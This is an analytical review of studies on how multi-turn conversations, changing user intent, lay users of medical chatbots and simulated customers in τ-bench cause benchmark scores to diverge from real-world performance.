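The definition of aptitude is generous, however. On a task with a right answer, a model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only two, its success rate falls by 80 percentage points and its unreliability rises to 100, but its aptitude is still 100. The distinction is useful to a developer, who can try to make a model that sometimes succeeds do so more often, but the average is more relevant to a person who has the conversation only once.

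Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its replies, doesn't solve the problem. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero reduced its unreliability in FULL from 17.8 to 2.8, but its unreliability in SHARDED stayed at around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at zero, and one different word in an early reply can change everything that follows.

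### The model's own earlier replies

Laban and colleagues found that models often propose a full solution too early and fill in missing details with assumptions. The models then rely on that solution when new information arrives, and they give more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

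Another condition, in which the user ended a SHARDED conversation by restating every piece in one message, supports this explanation. The restatement raised GPT-4o's average on the four right-or-wrong tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below its 90.9 in CONCAT. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation probably caused most of the remaining 14-point gap. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask a struggling model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

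Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested more directly how a model's earlier replies affect its last one. They took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last reply again. Of 595 conversations that had failed, 303 now succeeded, while 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed. The overall success rate rose from 69 to 75 per cent.

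Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, since a second attempt can differ from the first. But when Li and colleagues compared the edited versions with unedited repeats on 40 conversations with the small model Qwen3-14B, the edited ones did much better. Removing earlier replies helped a great deal with software commands but hurt with Python functions, where a half-finished program is presumably worth keeping.

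### Would a real user put the model right?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put much of the blame on the simulated user, which never corrects a wrong assumption. If a model says that Jay needs three hours, the user simply supplies the next fact, and the model may take this as approval. Liu and colleagues also defend early answers, arguing that developers train models to be helpful and that most people would rather have a provisional answer than a string of questions.

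This is a fair objection to treating 39 per cent as an estimate for real conversations. A user who knows that snowballs melt would probably say that three hours is wrong. But Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user wants. That doesn't fit the experiment, in which the user has revealed every piece by the end and the same models succeed when they read the pieces as a list. They also say that models of all sizes lose about 60 per cent of their performance, but in the results they reanalysed, models keep 61 per cent on average.

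Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second model, the mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant answers. The mediator follows rules drawn from earlier failures, such as treating a user who hasn't approved a solution as dissatisfied. They report substantial improvements for several models.

Laban and colleagues think their test understates the problem, because their simulated user states the goal in the first message and eventually supplies everything the model needs, while real people misunderstand terms, give up in frustration or ask for things that can't be done. Each side describes something people do, and the two tendencies have opposite effects. Nobody can say which effect is larger without conversations between these models and people who have the need in question.

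### Users who change their minds

In the original experiment, the user adds facts but never changes the goal. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026), which shares two researchers with that experiment, drops this restriction. It builds each conversation backwards from a single-turn task, so that by the last message the user wants exactly what that task asked for, and the benchmark's own scoring program can check the final answer. Earlier, the user may hold back a detail, give one and later change it, or ask for something related and then switch tasks. In the main experiment, each of these happens twice, over as many as seven messages.

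When tasks were spread over several turns instead of given in one message, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent on school maths and from 80 to 71 on database queries. On software repairs, its score fell from 86 to 80 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86 to 84. Three other models, including GPT 5.1, fell to zero on the repairs, partly because of the test's rules. Each model could use its tools 100 times per message, and GPT 5.1 ran out. Tack and colleagues had raised the limit to 200 for two models that often reached it, and one of these, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 76 per cent in both conditions.

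They also tested each kind of change separately:

| What the user does (twice) | GPT 5.5, maths (%) | GPT 5.5, database (%) | GPT 5.1, maths (%) | GPT 5.1, database (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says everything in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 98.0 | 72 |
| Adds a detail later | 96.0 | 76 | 97.0 | 72 |
| Changes a detail | 97.0 | 77 | 96.5 | 72 |
| Switches to a related task | 87.5 | 65 | 87.0 | 59 |

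Adding details later lowers these models' scores only slightly on the database questions, although it lowered scores sharply in the 2025 experiment. With 100 questions, a difference of four points could easily be chance. The models are newer, but the users are also easier to follow, because they hold back only a couple of details and introduce them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Adding details later did more harm in web research, where GPT 5.5 fell from 65 to 46 per cent.

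Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, studied changes that the user proposes and then drops. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks adapted from four of the six in the 2025 experiment. In one, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, which comes to $300. Partway through, the user suggests two bags and then either accepts the change, making the answer $150, or withdraws it. In another version the user asks two questions about the number of bags and changes nothing. Eight models averaged:

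| Version | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7 |
| Several turns | 55.4 |
| Several turns, with two clarifying questions | 51.0 |
| Several turns, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9 |
| Several turns, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4 |

Models' accuracy fell more when the user made a suggestion and then explicitly rejected it than when the user let it stand. In a problem about two people's earnings, the user proposed raising one person's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 in its calculation. Chen and colleagues examined the conversations that models got right without the suggestion but wrong after the user had made and rejected it. The rejected content appeared in 60 per cent of those wrong answers.

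Several recent models' scores on Python functions barely fell when the user merely revealed the task in stages. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96 to 93 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98 to 95. Claude Sonnet 5 fell further, from 97 to 88, and scored 58 after two clarifying questions that changed nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' recent work on coding assistants, which people use over many turns, has made models more robust in this area. The same models did far worse on the other three kinds of task.

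### The ceiling on the database tasks

The six stronger models in Intent-Eval solved between 92 and 99 per cent of the database tasks when the instructions came in one message, but between 36 and 43 per cent when they came over several turns. Over several turns, five of the six solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, solved 41. When models of such different ability score so similarly, something in the test may be limiting their scores.

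One possible explanation is that Laban and colleagues counted a model's best attempt, whereas Chen and colleagues scored only the last reply. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best database score in the 2025 SHARDED condition was also only 51.3.

The pieces might also have lost information. Intent-Eval's own results can't rule this out, because its one-message versions all keep the original wording and none is equivalent to CONCAT. But the tasks come from the 2025 experiment, where the best model scored 95.5 on the database pieces in list form. Chen and colleagues also checked a sample of the simulated user's messages and found that 98.6 per cent of those meant to convey a piece of the task did so properly.

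Training can raise scores above 43 per cent. Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 4 26B, one of the six models, on conversations of the same kind, and its database score rose from 42.1 to 64.5 per cent. Even ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised it to 61.7 per cent.

The way these requests begin may be a better explanation. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the original instruction is to list the names of stores that have more than the average number of products. The split version begins with "Let's find large stores", and only later does the user explain what "large" means and that the answer should contain nothing but names. Many managers would like to see each store's number of products beside its name, but the scoring program compares the query's results with the stored answer, so it would probably mark the extra column wrong. In the database tasks tested by Tack and colleagues,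 the user's first message states what to return and leaves out only conditions on which entries qualify. Gradual disclosure lowered scores on those tasks little or not at all.

If this is right, the test penalises habits that strong models share, and training on similar database tasks removes some of those habits. The low scores would then overstate how often a model misunderstands what someone wants from a database. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could give models the simulated user's messages as a single list, or check whether the other models solved the same tasks as the model that solved 45.

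### Recent models and training remedies

Newer models still score lower in SHARDED than in FULL on the original test. Li and colleagues ran all six tasks on five models, scoring only the final reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest in FULL but dropped more than Luna. None of these studies covers the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

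Training can remove much of the gap, at least on the test itself. A model can usually solve the task when it sees all the pieces together, and Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) build on this in *Found in Conversation*. They first train the model to wait or ask when something is missing. This alone makes it too hesitant, so they add a second stage that uses two copies of the model. One copy reads the pieces as a list while the other goes through the conversation, and training pushes the second copy's final answer, word by word, towards what the first would have written.

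They measure success as the share of the gap that training closes, R = (M′ − M)/(C − M), where M and M′ are the multi-turn scores before and after training and C is the original model's score on the list. A model that scores 90 on the list and improves from 50 to 80 over several turns has an R of 0.75. On school maths, five models that are small by current standards (3 to 14 billion parameters) closed between 75 and 100 per cent of the gap. With a little further training, most of the improvement carried over to database queries and software commands. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning that rewards a model both for correct answers and for holding off on answering.

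These results are strong evidence that training can help. They are weaker evidence that it helps in conversations with people, because *Found in Conversation* trains and tests models on the same kind of simulated user, who always has another fact to add and never loses patience. A model that learns to wait will do well with such a user, but it may become less helpful to someone who asks one vague question and wants a rough answer.

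## Medical advice tested by exam, by simulated patient and by members of the public

The simulated user in the snowball problem always supplies every fact eventually, but a person with a bad headache may never mention how suddenly the pain began because they don't know it matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues had members of the public describe a medical problem to a chatbot and decide what to do about it. The Oxford-led team also tested the same chatbots on exam questions and with simulated patients, so the results show how well each substitute predicts what happens with people.

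*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice to patients, cites a poll in which 32 per cent of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also describes the person's life and medical history, much of which is irrelevant, so participants have to work out what to tell the chatbot.

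Participants chose the care they needed from five options: looking after themselves, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. The three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the combined list.

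Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions, 600 times per model.

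| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition (%) | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant (%) | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 | – |
| Participant names one in the final answer (%) | 34.5 or less | 34.5 or less | 34.5 or less | 47 |
| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

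The control group's 47 per cent comes from a news report, heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

### How the correct conditions got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69 per cent of the time in conversation with participants. The participants' answers named one even less often, by 34 percentage points or more.

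To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

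The models also mishandled the information that participants did give them. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line, although all the participants lived in the UK.

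In one example, two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. Bean and colleagues treat the example mainly as evidence that models respond inconsistently to similar messages, but it also shows the danger of users leaving out a symptom and of chatbots giving advice without asking questions.

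Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' full lists. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". A benchmark that gives credit for any correct suggestion would miss this problem, as would one that ignores the order in which a reply presents information. *CARE-Bench* gives an example of a chatbot's reply to a dizzy person that leaves the one thing the person needs to do next until the end.

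Some of the fall from 94.9 per cent arose because people and models had different tasks. Bean and colleagues asked the models directly for relevant conditions, whereas a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor. If the model replied "go to hospital now" without naming a disease, the conversation counted as a miss even though the advice may have been right. A model that lists many possibilities also has more chances of a match than a person who names one. Scoring errors explain very little of the fall, since automatic and manual scoring disagreed on only 4 of 200 answers.

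These differences don't affect the comparison with the control group, who answered the same questions under the same rules and did better. The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the controls' 47 per cent success rate corresponds to odds of 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.50 for chatbot users, or a success rate of about 33.5 per cent. The controls were therefore about 40 per cent more likely to name a relevant condition, which is a large difference. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* misread the odds ratio and reported that they were 76 per cent more likely.

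Bean and colleagues don't establish why the controls did better. One possible reason is that someone who looks up symptoms and lands on an NHS page about gallstones sees the condition named at the top, whereas a chatbot's reply may mention it once among several others.

### Choosing the right care

For most patients, getting to the right service matters more than naming the disease. Chatbot users were no worse than the controls at choosing the right service, and each chatbot group scored within about two percentage points of the control group. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43.0 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

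All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. GPT-4o users may have done so slightly less. In random pairings of a GPT-4o user with a control, the GPT-4o user chose the more urgent care 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Bean and colleagues did not consider this difference statistically significant.

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, says that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The transcripts support this, because telling someone with a brain bleed to lie down could kill them. But people who asked a chatbot and people who searched the web both chose care poorly, and the trial doesn't show that the chatbot group chose worse.

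The scores of the models tested alone would still have misled anyone choosing between them. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right care 64.7 per cent of the time, Command R+ 55.5 per cent and Llama 3 48.8 per cent. No group of users scored above 44.2 per cent, so GPT-4o's users scored at least 20 points below the model alone, and its 16-point lead over Llama 3 almost disappeared. GPT-4o's users were still more willing than the controls to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. Their trust, like that of the blind users of GPT-4o, was a poor guide to how much the system had helped them.

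The models themselves were less accurate at choosing care than at identifying conditions. Even participants who gave GPT-4o every relevant fact and followed its advice perfectly would have chosen the wrong care about a third of the time.

### Exam questions as a substitute

Developers often support claims about a model's medical ability with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected the 236 questions that mentioned a condition relevant to one of their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

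The exam score was higher than the participants' success rate in 56 of 60 comparisons (ten scenarios, three models and two questions). The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of about 60 per cent, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam while fewer than 20 per cent of participants succeeded. An exam question states the relevant facts and offers a short list of answers, so the model doesn't have to get information from a user or make its advice clear to them.

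The size of these differences means little, because choosing from a list of answers is easier than naming a condition. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results, which is more useful to know. If the exam scores had been consistently 40 points too high, a developer could still have used them to find the scenarios in which people would struggle.

That finding is less certain than it sounds, because only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and only ten concerned the brain bleed. A single tinnitus question changes the score by 17 points, and this kind of noise would hide a moderate correlation. The researchers also added the comparisons with exams and simulated patients after registering the plan for the main trial.

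### Simulated patients as a substitute

For the other substitute, Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms, use lay language and keep its messages reasonably short. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, 300 conversations in all, and then answered the same two questions.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, at least 26 points above the human result, and chose the right care 57.3 per cent of the time, about 14 points above it. Their score on conditions was still much closer to the human result than the 94.9 per cent the models scored alone, but their score on care was no closer than the models' average of 56.3 per cent.

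The simulated patients also varied far less than people. For each combination of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were runs of one program with the same instructions, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right care or none did. Human participants with the same scenario and model made different choices, partly because they mentioned different symptoms.

To see whether simulated patients at least struggled with the same scenarios as people, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model:

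human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

Each of the ten scenarios is one data point for the fitted line. A coefficient b of 0.33 means that if simulated patients score 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, human participants score 3.3 points higher on average. If the simulation matched people exactly, b would be 1 and a would be 0.

| Model consulted | b for choice of care | b for conditions |
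|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The margins are wide because there are only ten scenarios per model. If they are 95 per cent intervals, as elsewhere in the paper, the coefficient for choice of care could be from 0.08 to 0.58 with GPT-4o and could be below zero with Command R+. All six intervals exclude 1, so the simulated scores can't replace human ones.

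Bean and colleagues conclude that the simulated scores on care were "only weakly predictive". This may be too harsh, because the regression coefficient, b, depends on the spread of the scores as well as on how closely they agree. It equals r × (s_human/s_simulated), where r is the correlation between the human and simulated scores and the s terms are their standard deviations. Simulated scores that are nearly all 0 or 100 can have a standard deviation of about 50 points. If the human scores then had a standard deviation of 20, b could not exceed about 0.4 even if the two sets of scores were perfectly correlated.

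The coefficients and their margins imply correlations of roughly 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. With so few scenarios, the true value behind a correlation of 0.7 could easily be 0.2 or 0.9. Simulated patients may therefore have been somewhat useful for finding the scenarios in which people choose the wrong care, but not for estimating how often they do.

The results give no sign that simulated patients were useful for conditions. But the interval for Command R+ extends to 0.5, so ten scenarios are too few to establish the paper's claim of "no relationship at all". A trial with many more scenarios could settle both points, and a better simulator might also be more useful.

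### Participants who were not ill

The trial is itself an artificial test. Its participants were role-playing, like the crowd workers in MultiWOZ, and were paid £2.25. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk, but acknowledge that participants felt none of the urgency or stress of a real emergency. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study of how chatbots communicate in role-played consultations, likewise warns that low stakes may have dampened people's emotional responses.

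Real patients could do better or worse than the trial's participants. A GP who worked on the trial argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that patients describe their symptoms vaguely and misunderstand explanations. The participants had an advantage because they could read the symptoms off a page in clear English. But real patients can answer questions that the page doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on one side, and they have a much stronger reason to keep asking.

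In its announcement, the University of Oxford calls for testing with "diverse, real users". The participants were diverse, since the researchers matched each group to the make-up of the UK population, but none was a prospective user with the symptoms in question. Bean and colleagues propose moving to more realistic conditions once systems succeed with written scenarios. This order is sensible for protecting patients, although the Let's Go bus line shows that success with role-playing participants may not carry over to real users.

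The single decision in each scenario also covers only part of how patients use chatbots. *More than Decision Support* (2026) recruited 42 people in China who had a current health problem and expected several medical appointments, and had them keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks. Seven people dropped out and ten wrote entries that were too brief or irrelevant, which left 25 usable diaries. Those who remained may be more diligent than most patients, but they kept using chatbots over a series of appointments instead of stopping after one choice of care.

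### Real patients and newer models

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Better medical knowledge alone could have done little to help participants name conditions, because the models already named them about 95 per cent of the time when they had the facts. To help more, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its advice easier to use. Later studies suggest that a chatbot can get the facts it needs by interviewing the patient, but they do not establish whether patients then make better decisions.

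The best evidence on interviewing comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with Google's medical system AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions for each stage of a consultation. It asked about the symptoms, followed up on missing details and summarised its understanding for the patient to correct before suggesting possible diagnoses.

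AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final one, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 90 per cent of cases, and its top three included it in 75 per cent. In the Oxford trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, so AMIE apparently lost much less information. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a longer list has a better chance of including the right diagnosis. The clinic's doctors also received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnosis they recorded.

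The patients had already booked an appointment, so the study could not test whether AMIE would have helped them decide whether to seek care. It also didn't measure whether they could pick out the right diagnosis from AMIE's list, the step where the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy.

In earlier studies with trained actors playing patients, AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to that of primary care doctors and in some respects better. With real patients, blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the patient and having AMIE's notes, so their higher ratings don't show that the tests with actors overrated AMIE.

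A doctor watched every chat by screen sharing, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but never had to. Afterwards the doctor corrected any mistakes with the patient. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats, and notes that Google's parent company funded the study. Brodeur and colleagues excluded emergencies, mental health problems, pregnant patients and people who could only take part by phone. These conditions are very different from those of a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night, on a phone and with nobody watching.

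Some evidence also shows what patients do after using an AI system. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of both the care patients intended to seek and the care they received. Using the system reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. This is encouraging, but the system was built for assessing symptoms, so the result may not apply to general chatbots. Evidence on actual behaviour is scarce. A review of research on health chatbots, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that experiments and surveys about self-diagnosis relied largely on what people said they would do.

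Users with medical training can benefit a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero. Medical students know which details matter and can judge a suggestion better than most people. The cases were also much harder to solve unaided than the common conditions in the Oxford trial, so a model had more room to help. Training doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

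A larger trial with lay participants ended in China in July 2025, but its registration, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, gives no results. Each of the 6,360 participants read one of 48 scenarios, answered without help and then answered again using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The 48 scenarios should allow firmer conclusions than the Oxford trial's ten. However, one rule could favour DeepSeek, because the researchers excluded its users if they finished in under six minutes but search engine users only if they finished in under three. This may have removed more of the hasty participants from the DeepSeek group.

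Researchers have also proposed remedies for the communication problems. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, wants the public to be taught how to use chatbots for health questions, and discusses whether the NHS should do the teaching. A trial in Pakistan is testing a change to the chatbot instead. According to its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, it began recruiting 220 people in July 2026. It compares ordinary GPT-4o with GPT-4o instructed to ask about the person's symptoms and history before suggesting anything, and then to list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what care to seek. Because both versions use the same model, any improvement would have to come from how it conducts the conversation. Participants will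 again work from written scenarios.

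## Simulated and human customers: τ-bench

The Oxford researchers used simulated patients to find out how well a program could replace people, but developers of customer-service agents mostly test with simulated customers alone. The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In 2026, two research groups ran its tasks with people playing the customers.

### One script, one right outcome

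The agent in τ-bench is a language model that can use tools, such as a command that cancels an order. It receives a company's written policy and can search a database of invented customers. The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In the original version, GPT-4 played the customer from a script and could not see the policy, the database or the agent's use of its tools.

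In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The script describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The agent should return the bottle and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final version and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could also score 1 after breaking the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation.

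This scoring works only if each script leads to a single outcome. A script that didn't mention payment, for example, could end with a refund to a card in one run and to a gift card in another. Yao and colleagues therefore had an agent attempt each script and rewrote the script until they found no ambiguities. So the customers in τ-bench, unlike many real customers, have already decided exactly what they want.

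Fixed scripts also let testers repeat a conversation, and Yao and colleagues use the repeats to measure reliability. Their pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no failure. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61 per cent of shop conversations, but its pass^8 was only about 25 per cent. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent (0.61 to the eighth power), so GPT-4o evidently solved some tasks reliably and others almost never. This would be hard to measure with human customers, because a person can't repeat the same conversation seven more times as if it were new.

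Newer benchmarks have kept the simulated customer. *T1-Bench* (2026) runs conversations from a range of service industries without human participants. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers. Of the eleven earlier benchmarks it lists, nine have users who show no emotion.

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 US adults online to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people did each task, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

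The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, depending on the simulator. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people. The 14-point gap is about five times its standard error, but it overstates the typical difference because it is the largest of many.

The simulators were wordier and more cooperative than people. These figures are for GPT-4o:

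| Share of the customer's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human customer typed only a name and a postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method together, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

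Zhou and colleagues say that such customers put the agent in "easy mode". This is plausible, since an agent that gets every detail at once has less to find out. But they didn't vary these habits one at a time, so their results can't show which ones raise the agent's score, or by how much.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues calculate a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how the customer gives out information, questions and expressions of certainty, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success with simulated and human customers, and the sixth compares the ratings that models and people give the agent.

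Each behavioural score averages several measures of this form:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

Here M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 1.0/30.0, or about 7, for short messages and 48 for politeness.

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index among the models, 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not always more human-like customers. GPT-4o mini scored 72.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

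The index is a rough measure of resemblance. A simulator loses as much for doing something in 2 per cent of messages when people do it in 1 per cent as for doing something in 60 per cent when people do it in 30. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the score for reactions to errors counts words like "instead" in all messages, whether or not the agent has made an error.

The comparison of success rates measures prediction instead. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculate:

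calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

In this formula, hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on group i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the group's share of the tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones with simulated customers, and on 60 and 40 per cent with people. If the groups are the same size, the agent averages 55 per cent with the simulator and 50 per cent with people, a gap of 5 points. The calibration error is 15 points, because the differences on easy and hard tasks partly cancel out in the averages but not in the calibration error.

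The same calculation between groups of people gives an error of 8.1 points, because chance alone produces some error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B had errors between 8.1 and 8.7 points, so they predicted the agent's success with people about as well as another group of people did. Half of the 31 simulators had an error of 12.3 points or less. Calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the overall success rates, so the agent's success rate with each of these simulators was within about 12 points of its rate with people.

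The simulators that behaved most like people were not the best at predicting success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes, 60.3, while DeepSeek V3.1 had a calibration error of 11.9. Across all 31 simulators, the correlation between average behavioural score and calibration error is only about −0.15, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Chance may be hiding a somewhat stronger relationship, because most of the errors are not far above the 8.1 points expected between groups of people. Still, a developer who picked a simulator because it sounded human had little reason to expect more accurate scores.

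### Success according to the database and the customer

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers hardly agreed with the automatic score. Participants reported success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0, and judged 33 per cent of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Neither measure is fully reliable. A participant can't see the database, and may leave happy after the agent has exchanged the wrong lamp. A correct refusal can look like a failure to the customer but still score 1, as did 81 per cent of the conversations that people described as blocked by company policy. Some of the scripts and stored answers were also faulty. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) note in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that researchers have found flawed and ambiguous tasks in τ-bench, and that a later version,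 τ³-bench, fixes problems in earlier versions. With corrected tasks, people and the program might agree more often.

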